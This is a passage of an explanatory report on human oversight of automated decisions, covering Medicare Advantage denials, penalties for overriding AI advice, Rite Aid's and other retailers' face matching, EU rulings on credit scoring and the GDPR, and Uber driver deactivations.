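A higher appeal rate only slightly narrows the estimate of how many denials were wrong. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If those figures are exactly 12% and 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were.

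These are also error rates for denials rather than for the tool, because they leave out every forecast that did not lead to a denial. A reversed denial does not prove that the forecast was wrong, since a physician may have denied care for unrelated reasons, or the patient may have sent new medical records with the appeal. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims in the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some denials were reversed for legal reasons rather than because someone reassessed the patient's case.

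The insurer could estimate how often denials are wrong by having independent physicians review a random sample of them, including denials that were not appealed. With 400 cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. To test the forecast itself, the insurer would need to compare it with how long patients needed care, in cases where nobody had used the forecast to decide when payment should stop.

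### When overriding costs the employee more than following

A company can discourage overrides without a written target. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and the business school ESMT Berlin, studied how managers treat people who reject AI advice. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports that workers in the study received an AI recommendation and could follow it or decide for themselves, and that managers then evaluated the results and adjusted the workers' bonuses.

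Workers who overrode the AI received lower bonuses even when their decisions were better. They had also put in more effort, according to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*. Neither account gives the number of participants or how much lower the bonuses were.

Punishing staff only for overrides that fail can still lead them to follow advice they believe is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary extra week in a nursing home costs an insurer $2,000, while sending a patient home a week too early does $6,000 of harm to the patient and the insurer. Suppose also that a coordinator loses $100 of bonus for each extension that proves unnecessary.

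| Coordinator's choice | Forecast | Cost to insurer and patient | Cost to coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | Right | $0 | $0 |
| Follow the forecast | Too short | $6,000 | $0 |
| Extend the stay | Right | $2,000 | $100 |
| Extend the stay | Too short | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coordinator thinks there is a 70% chance that the forecast is too short. Following the forecast costs the insurer and patient 0.7 × $6,000 = $4,200 on average, compared with 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 for extending the stay. But the coordinator does better by following the forecast, because that costs them nothing, while extending the stay costs them 0.3 × $100 = $30 on average.

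If the harm to both insurer and patient counts, the cost rule for overrides says the coordinator should extend the stay when the forecast is more than 25% likely to be too short (2,000/(2,000 + 6,000)). But the threshold based on the coordinator's own interests is 100% (100/(100 + 0)). If managers also penalise successful overrides, as they did in the experiment, even a coordinator who is certain the forecast is too short has a reason to follow it. A target that counts every extra day, justified or not, would have the same effect.

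In principle, the insurer could restore the 25% threshold by also deducting $300 for each forecast that the coordinator wrongly followed, since 100/(100 + 300) is 25%. But these mistakes are harder to notice because the patient has gone home. If only one in ten were discovered, the deduction would have to be $3,000. Dropping the $100 penalty would be simpler. The coordinator would then have no money at stake and could decide on clinical grounds.

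### Needing approval is different from being punished

Staff can be willing to override a recommendation even when doing so takes extra effort. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores the risk in each report, and staff decide whether the county should investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises a study of the hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

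With an approval step, an employee must explain the disagreement to someone who can accept the explanation, whereas a length-of-stay target counts the extra days whatever the reason. The hotline study did not compare the two, so it cannot show that the approval step made staff more careful. It does show that an employer can control overrides without losing all the useful ones.

Permission to override alone is not enough, though. The human monitors in Sele and Chugunova's study were free to intervene but did so less often on the least accurate recommendations. Hotline staff may have differed because they had other information about the family to compare with the score. A naviHealth coordinator who has spoken to the patient and the therapist also has such information, while a physician who sees only the file, and perhaps does not read all of it, has less.

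### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires deployers, such as employers, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027.

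An override button would help to satisfy Article 14, but an employee who loses a bonus for pressing it arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. Neither article expressly forbids employers from penalising overrides or setting targets for agreement with the system, so regulators and courts will have to decide when such pressure goes too far. A European version of nH Predict might not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits such as healthcare. A system that a private insurer uses to decide claims under its own policies might fall outside that category.

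The EU's Platform Work Directive is more explicit. It covers digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery companies, that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Platforms must have enough people to oversee these systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

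Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Employees depend on those laws for protection because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer. In a country that missed the deadline, a delivery company employee who reinstates a courier against the system's recommendation may still have to rely on ordinary employment law. The directive does not protect staff who override systems at insurers, banks or shops.

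### The case for limiting discretion

There are good reasons to limit how freely staff can depart from a forecast. Ross and Herman note that for decades nursing homes profited by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Patients usually prefer to be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former naviHealth employees considered the tool useful and objected only to how managers applied it. In a 2022 paper, executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. But the company profits from those savings, which could also come from cutting necessary care.

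Limits can also make treatment more consistent. Without them, two patients with the same injury and needs might get 14 days from one coordinator and 28 from another. Discretion can also be unfair. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises Albright's research on Kentucky, where judges given bail recommendations were more likely to override them with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. This widened the racial gap in detention before trial.

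At the Allegheny hotline, discretion had the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation, and that staff narrowed it to 9%. An organisation therefore cannot assume that either the system or its staff will be fairer, and has to compare the results for each group with and without the overrides.

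Tight limits may also lead staff to use their discretion less openly. The same summary describes research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. Coordinators enter the answers nH Predict uses for its forecast, such as how much help a patient needs to reach the toilet. A coordinator who cannot openly extend a stay could describe the patient as weaker than they are. nH Predict would then forecast a longer stay, the actual stay would match the forecast, and the record would show no disagreement.

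Consistency is worth less when the rule ignores relevant facts. If every patient gets the average stay of 17 days, some leave too early and others stay too long. A cap on total extra days makes this worse, because one patient's extension uses up days that another may need. Rationing overrides improved results at the vending-machine retailer, but a worker who ran out of overrides there left some snacks in the wrong machine, which is less harmful than ending a patient's care too early.

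An insurer could instead list the accepted reasons for an extension without limiting the number of extensions. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, so a patient who needs 16 more days of it could get an extension whatever the forecast, as long as they met the other conditions for a nursing-home stay. A doctor's order to keep weight off a broken leg could also trigger a review, whatever the forecast. Two coordinators would then be more likely to treat the same patient alike, and neither would have to risk a bonus to do so. The coordinator could ask a supervisor about reasons not on the list, as the Allegheny staff did.

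Managers could still compare coordinators' average stays to find unusual patterns. naviHealth's spokesperson described the 1% target in a similar way, as a prompt to look at the reasons. To keep this check fair, supervisors should review a random sample of each coordinator's cases, including those where the patient left on the forecast date, and be willing to conclude that any extra days were right.

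## Rite Aid's face-matching alerts: acting on personal data without knowing the error rate

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used a face-matching system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Store staff could reject an alert if they thought it was wrong, but they had little to judge it by. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, sued in December 2023, alleging that Rite Aid never measured how often the alerts were wrong (FTC, 2023).

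Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. In a statement quoted by Alder in the HIPAA Journal, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

### From a photograph to a confrontation

According to the FTC, the system worked in four steps:

1. Staff added a person's photo to a watchlist, with a name, year of birth and alleged behaviour if they knew them. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.
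2. Cameras captured the faces of people entering the store. The software compared them with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score.
3. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, staff received both photos and an instruction on their phones. They generally did not see the score.
4. Staff who believed the match followed the instruction. For most people on the watchlist, this was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

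Staff were supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave. But by July 2020, most entries on the watchlist had no name. Staff recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry.

Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but the company rarely checked that staff had received it. The training mostly covered how to use the software and never covered how to compare two faces. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe the person or offer customer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

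The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts described each match as only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion. Rite Aid asked neither vendor for test results. It should have realized from the disclaimer that it would have to find the error rate itself, although a disclaimer does not show that software is inaccurate, and a vendor cannot control how blurred a store's photos are.

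### Nine hundred sightings in five days

One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, in cities from New York to Los Angeles. Staff acted on these alerts several times, including by asking customers to leave. The average store would have received about seven alerts, which a local manager could have mistaken for repeated visits by one person. Anyone comparing alerts across stores would have known that one person could not have set them all off.

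Staff in the Bronx created another entry in May 2020, and it led to over 1,000 alerts by July. That was nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in the period, so the total must have been more than 20,000. Over 99% of the entry's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

Sharing a watchlist between stores makes such errors more likely. Suppose 1,000 people enter a store each day, the software compares each of them with 20,000 faces, and one comparison in a million produces a false match. The store would make 20 million comparisons and receive about 20 false alerts a day. If it compared visitors with only 100 people from its own watchlist, it would receive about one false alert every ten days.

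Rite Aid's managers had several chances to notice the problem.

| Stage | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The vendor would not vouch for the software's accuracy | Ask for test results, or test it on volunteers |
| Pilot | Rite Aid did not measure the rate of false alerts | Measure it before adding stores |
| Enrolment | An employee told a vendor that most photos from the face-matching cameras were inadequate | Reject photos that fail the company's own standards |
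| Alert | The two photos showed obviously different people | Leave the customer alone and record the error |
| Comparison between stores | Over 2,000 alerts in eight months placed the same person in distant stores within an implausibly short time | Suspend the entry automatically |
| Review | Staff left about two-thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome | Follow up a random sample and calculate the error rate |

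The sample has to be random because the alerts with a recorded outcome may not be typical of the rest, just as appealed insurance denials may not be typical of all denials.

### Who the errors harmed

The FTC alleges that staff followed, searched and publicly accused customers because of false alerts, and stopped some from buying medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case, the system matched a Black woman with a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Comparing her with the photo should have prevented this, so asking a person to check a match is a weak safeguard.

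Who faced these risks also depended on where Rite Aid installed the system. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face matching were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have it ((60/20) ÷ (40/80) = 6).

Alerts were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the watchlist entry had a typically female name. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, and the FTC concludes in its press release that the system was more likely to produce false alerts in stores in Black and Asian communities. But the complaint gives no error rate for any neighbourhood, and Rite Aid's records were too incomplete to calculate a reliable one. The software may have been worse at recognising Black and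 Asian faces, as many such systems were, or the cameras in those stores may have taken poorer photos.

### What a perfect system would not fix

Some of these harms came from inaccurate matches, and others from Rite Aid's decisions about whom to scan, what to tell them and how long to keep their photos.

| Harm | Type | What would happen if every match were correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing the wrong person | Ethical | Mismatches would end, but staff could still put an innocent person on the watchlist |
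| Unequal error rates | Ethical | These would end |
| Scanning some communities more than others | Ethical | This would remain |
| Collecting faces secretly | Ethical | This would remain |
| The ban and the deletion of data and models | Commercial | The FTC's main argument for them would largely disappear |
| Lost customers | Commercial | Fewer would leave over false accusations, but some might still object to being scanned |
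| Litigation | Commercial | Claims over false matches would end, but disputes over secrecy and data security could continue |

Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told staff to keep it secret. Customers who did not know they were on the watchlist could not challenge their entries. Rite Aid also generally kept watchlist photos indefinitely.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. It gave the company 45 days to delete the system's photos and videos and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received this material to delete it.

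The ban probably disrupted Rite Aid's operations very little, because the company had stopped using the system in 2020. It had also filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC sued. A ban would cause more disruption at a chain that relied on face matching every day. The FTC's complaint contains no estimate of how many customers Rite Aid lost.

Before Rite Aid uses another biometric security system, it must have evidence that the system is accurate. The FTC says the company must also notify people in writing when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them, and must investigate their complaints. Written notice could help someone whom the software recognised correctly but staff had wrongly accused of theft.

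The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order by failing to check properly whether its vendors could protect personal information. More accurate face matching would not have resolved this data security allegation.

### Bunnings and the duty to tell customers

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, got into legal trouble over face matching for reasons that did not depend on false matches. It used the technology in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* summarises the Australian Privacy Commissioner's 2024 findings against the company: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, and scanning everyone was out of proportion to the problem.

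On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal partly overturned that decision (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). According to the *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, the tribunal held that Bunnings' circumstances justified a significant intrusion into customers' privacy. Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders, its large stores sold axes and drills that people could use as weapons, and it had limited the data it kept.

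The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the system and lacked adequate policies for running it. According to the OAIC, the tribunal also held that Bunnings should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment. Deleting facial data within milliseconds did not exempt the company from privacy law.

The Commissioner did not appeal, but advised retailers not to treat the ruling as "a green light". Bunnings plans to introduce face matching gradually in Australia from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. It already uses the technology in 32 stores on New Zealand's North Island, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026).

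### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative, avoided several of Rite Aid's mistakes when it tested facial recognition technology (FRT) in 25 stores from February to September 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial and found that it complied with the Privacy Act. The Commissioner's office describes the safeguards in *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*.

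| | Rite Aid, according to the FTC | Foodstuffs trial |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | Anyone suspected of crime, including some children | People who had caused serious harm, but nobody under 18 |
| Where an entry applied | Stores across the country | One store |
| Match threshold | Chosen with the vendors | 90%, raised to 92.5% during the trial |
| Check before action | Staff with no training in comparing faces | Two trained members of staff |
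| Outcome records | Missing for about two-thirds of alerts over eight months | Kept, but with gaps |

The system scanned faces about 226 million times, counting repeat scans of the same people, and deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 (69%).

As with the mammography software's scores, a threshold of 90% did not mean that at least 90% of alerts were correct. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the current threshold at 93% and calls it an "accuracy level", which could lead readers to think that at least 93% of alerts are correct. Raising the threshold should reduce false alerts, but the system will also miss more people on the watchlist.

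Scarlatti, an analytics firm commissioned by Foodstuffs, estimated that face matching reduced serious harm by 16%, or about 100 incidents. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) attributes about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence. Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales, so few customers seem to have left. But these shops told customers about the scanning, and many people have little choice of supermarket. A chain that scanned faces secretly might lose more customers if those customers found out.

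The estimated effect on crime is less certain than it sounds. Sagen explains in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, that the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly. The evaluation then had to rely more on changes over time, which could have had other causes. Foodstuffs has since reported an estimated 13% reduction in serious harm from the start of the trial to July 2026.

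### How much human checking achieved

During the trial, staff approached nine people whom the system had misidentified and asked two of them to leave. Foodstuffs attributed all nine cases to failures in the human process, although the software had matched the wrong person each time and the human checks were meant to catch such errors.

The misidentification rate depends on whether it is calculated per alert or per person approached. Nine mistakes in 1,742 alerts is about one in 190. Staff approached about half of those who triggered alerts, so the rate among people approached is about one in 97. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, argued after an earlier count that mistakes should be compared with the number of people approached, because staff could not discover a mistaken identity in the same way if they never spoke to the person.

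The true rate could be higher. Sagen counts 117 alerts in which the checks either failed or may have failed, according to the Commissioner's full report. In 104 of these, the stores' notes did not make clear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both. If all 117 were wrongful approaches, the rate would be about one in seven. That is very unlikely, because incomplete notes don't mean that staff approached the wrong person, but better records would have shown the true rate.

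A second checker also helps less if both people look at the same poor photo. According to Sagen, the Commissioner found that Foodstuffs should have checked the watchlist for low-quality images before the trial, and that its failure to do so was one cause of a serious misidentification.

Checking the alerts still seems to have prevented many errors. Staff did not confirm 534 alerts, and many of these were probably false. At Rite Aid, similar alerts could have led an employee to ask the customer to leave. But face matching may have led staff to approach more innocent people. Sagen quotes the evaluator's view that this was the most likely result, because staff approached more people overall.

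It is also unclear whether the errors affected all ethnic groups equally. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) notes that developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population, so it may be less accurate for Māori and Pacific people. According to Sagen, the trial's records did not break down misidentifications by ethnicity. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that a woman whom staff wrongly removed from a Rotorua supermarket took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

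Foodstuffs now reviews its watchlists every three months and removes entries that cause too many false alerts. Such a review would eventually have removed Rite Aid's Bronx entry, but it would have come too late for the entry that produced 900 alerts in five days. An automatic limit, such as suspending an entry after two confirmed mismatches, would work faster.

### Violence against staff

Retailers argue that the risk of misidentifying a few customers must be weighed against violence towards their employees. Woolworths New Zealand began testing face matching in two Auckland supermarkets after incidents involving weapons rose by 360% in four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). The company's head of safety said some employees had faced death threats and stalking. Before the supermarket trial, Woolworths compared four suppliers'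 systems in an office area away from customers, a test Rite Aid could also have run.

The Australian Retail Council attributes about 60% of retail crime incidents to 10% of offenders and says repeat offenders are up to four times as likely to be violent (Kelly, 2026, *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*). Foodstuffs argues that security guards cannot reliably recognise repeat offenders from memory, particularly when the guard who dealt with them is off duty. Guards also misidentify people, and shops may not count those mistakes.

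On the trial's figures, face matching prevented about 11 serious incidents for each person staff were known to have wrongly approached. If the estimate is right, that is a strong argument for using it. But the benefit goes largely to staff and the harm to innocent shoppers, so the arrangement may still be unfair even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

The risk of violence also justifies only a narrow watchlist. Foodstuffs' current criteria include assault and threats, but also damage to goods and theft of high-value items. Rite Aid's list covered "dishonest" behaviour more generally. Including minor offences puts more people on the list and makes it harder for a retailer to justify a false accusation by citing threats with knives.

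Retailers should also compare face matching with other ways of protecting staff. Sagen reports that most people in a Foodstuffs survey preferred more security staff in principle. A chain could randomly assign similar stores to face matching or to extra guards at the same cost, then compare assaults and wrongful approaches. After an alert, Rite Aid most often told staff to confront the suspected offender, which could endanger them if the match was correct. Telling staff to keep their distance and call a trained guard would be safer. It might also prevent fewer incidents, since about half of the estimated benefit in New Zealand came from staff approaching people.

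## Credit scores in the EU's highest court: when following a score counts as an automated decision

At both Rite Aid and Foodstuffs, employees checked the software's matches before anyone approached a customer. In the European Union, whether such a check is a real human decision can determine whether a company may use a system at all. The relevant rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It applies when

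- there is a decision about a person;
- the decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's finances, work or behaviour);
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of the automated decisions Article 22 covers. An automatic order for bottled water falls outside Article 22 because it is not a decision about a person.

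The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, although the article is worded as a right. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

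### The score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

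On that view, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had supposedly decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision generally would not know how the score worked. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, closed this gap by holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

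The ruling does not define "strongly" as a percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so evidence of different behaviour could lead to a different result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

The ruling classifies the agency's score as an automated decision but does not settle whether the bank's refusal was one too. But a bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score would struggle to show that an employee's signature made the refusal a human decision. A bank that calculates its own scores also cannot attribute the decision to an outside agency.

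### A good score and a refused phone contract

In the second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency later gave her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but this information could not explain the refusal.

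The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A company must explain even a complex model concisely and intelligibly, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough.

The CJEU suggested that one acceptable approach might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 60. It could tell an applicant who scored 52 that the file shows debts of €6,000, and that debts of €2,000 would have raised the score to 61. The applicant could then check the debt figure and dispute it if it is wrong.

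This works only if the bank runs the changed figures through the model that produced the refusal. A simplified model built for customer letters might produce a different result, and a language model used to write the letter might produce a plausible reason unrelated to the score.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A bank that uses a vendor's model should therefore make sure the contract entitles it to the information it needs to give an explanation.

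### Two reviewers were not enough at Uber

Neither ruling examined what an employee must do for a decision to count as human. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that a specialised team had investigated each case, and that two members had to agree before it closed an account. The law firm De Clercq reports that a lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

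The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, it found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and that Uber had not made clear how qualified or knowledgeable the employees were. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that these three drivers could give their side. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes that there were also no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to drivers before making final decisions.

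Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview might not be enough in every case, since an employee could hold one and then ignore it. In the other three cases, Uber could not produce evidence that its employees had thought for themselves, but the ruling does not prove that they had failed to do so.

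The Ola case concerned information about automated decisions. TaxiPoint reports that Ola had to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" to allocate work. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, the court required information about the factors in a decision and their general weights. The court did not let the companies withhold everything as a trade secret, because they could have disclosed part of it. Eurofound, an EU agency, records that a court later imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply.

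Temporary measures can also count as automated decisions. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, the CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Drivers cannot earn money through the app while suspended, even if Uber later restores their accounts.

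Uber plans to appeal. The company says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

### One loan refusal, decided twice

Suppose the applicant who scored 52 wants to borrow €8,000 and repay €260 a month. The software recommends refusal, and an employee has to confirm it.

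In the first version, the employee sees only the score and the recommendation. They confirm 100 refusals in an hour, one every 36 seconds, and cannot approve anyone who scores below 60. The bank sends each refusal under the employee's name. A court could well conclude that the software made these decisions.

In the second version, a loan officer has 25 minutes for the file and can approve loans of up to €15,000 whatever the score. The officer phones the applicant and learns that €4,000 of the debt on file was repaid in June. With the correct debt, the score is 61 and the software recommends approval. But the applicant also mentions that their rent will rise by €250 in January. This will reduce what they have left each month after regular expenses from €450 to €200, which does not cover the repayment, so the officer refuses the loan.

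The applicant is refused both times, but only the second refusal rests on an employee's judgement. The bank's records should show this.

| Record | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the file | 36 seconds | 25 minutes |
| What the employee could see | Score and recommendation | Score, main factors and bank statements |
| Contact before the decision | None | Notes of the phone call |
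| New facts | None | Proof of the repaid debt; a letter about the rent |
| Authority | Cannot approve a score below 60 | Can approve up to €15,000 |
| Training | How to use the screen | How to interpret the score and assess a borrower's budget |
| Reason for refusal | "Score below 60" | "€200 a month left from January; repayment is €260" |

To check whether its officers review the software's refusals carefully, the bank could add a few test files with an obvious mistake, such as a debt listed twice, to their queue and see whether they notice. It should not rely on how often they reverse the software. Officers who uphold 95 of 100 refusals may have confirmed them without looking, or they may have reviewed them carefully and found the model usually right. Requiring a certain number of reversals would make the review look more independent but lead to worse lending decisions.

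### Duties before anyone disagrees

A bank that reviews refusals properly must still meet its other duties under the GDPR. Separately from Article 22, it needs a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. A legitimate interest may allow the bank to calculate a score, but it is not among the Article 22 exceptions that would let the software refuse the loan on its own.

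The bank must collect data for a specific purpose and not reuse it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. For example, it could not assume that it may use data from a loan application to decide whether to hire the same person. It should collect only what it needs, delete data it no longer needs and take reasonable steps to correct errors. A good process for updating records might have removed the repaid debt before the officer opened the file.

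Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins. Its examples include systematic and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, which would normally include credit scoring. The profiling does not have to be the sole basis for the decision, so the bank needs an assessment even if an officer reviews every file. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the bank will reduce them. For a credit score, the risks would include outdated debts and higher error rates for some groups of applicants.

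If a vendor runs the model for the bank, Article 28 requires a contract under which the vendor processes the data only on the bank's documented instructions. The contract should specify whether the vendor may use applicants' data to improve its products, because a vendor that does this for its own purposes becomes legally responsible for that use. The bank then needs to justify sharing the data, and the vendor needs to justify using it.

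A bank that does not want its data reused should prohibit the vendor from training on it, even with the names removed. It should also require the vendor to delete or return the data when the contract ends, and to get permission before passing it to subcontractors. If the vendor might already have trained a model on the data, the contract should require it to delete the model too, as the order against Rite Aid did.

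### Pasting a file into an outside AI service

An employee can bypass these arrangements in seconds. If a loan officer pastes an applicant's bank statement into a personal chatbot account to get a summary, the bank has disclosed the statement to a company with which it may have no contract. Depending on the account's settings and terms, that company might keep the text or use it to train a model.

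The statement could also reveal more than the officer intended. A payment to a clinic may indicate a health problem, and a monthly subscription may show trade union membership. The GDPR gives both kinds of information extra protection. Deleting the applicant's name may not make the statement anonymous, because an employer, a street and a salary together can identify someone.

If the disclosure counts as a personal data breach, the bank normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The bank may never find out, because the conversation is in the employee's private account. This also makes the loan decision harder to explain. If the summary lists a repaid debt as still owed and the officer refuses the loan because of it, the bank's records will not show where the mistake came from.

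A ban on outside services is hard to enforce if staff have no other way to summarise long documents. The bank could give them an approved service with a contract that prohibits training on the bank's data, limits how long the provider keeps it and lets the bank see what staff entered. The bank would still need a lawful basis for each use, and staff should enter only the data they need.

### Rules that are changing

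The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would state when fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions.

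According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the changes to Article 22 appeared to be missing from an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The Council announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

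The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of the EU rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with safeguards, which took effect in February 2026. In California, businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the state privacy regulator's rules by 1 January 2027.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software alone make a significant decision? | Only under the three exceptions | Usually, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Yes, but the business must give notice beforehand |
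| What makes a decision human? | Involvement that is more than symbolic | "Meaningful human involvement", considering how far the decision relied on profiling | Someone who can interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |
| What can the person ask for? | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | Information about how the system reached the result, and an opt-out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person |

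Under California's rules, significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. But the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by a federal financial privacy law, so many consumer loans will fall outside the rules. The rules are likely to matter more to employers that use software to hire, promote or dismiss people.

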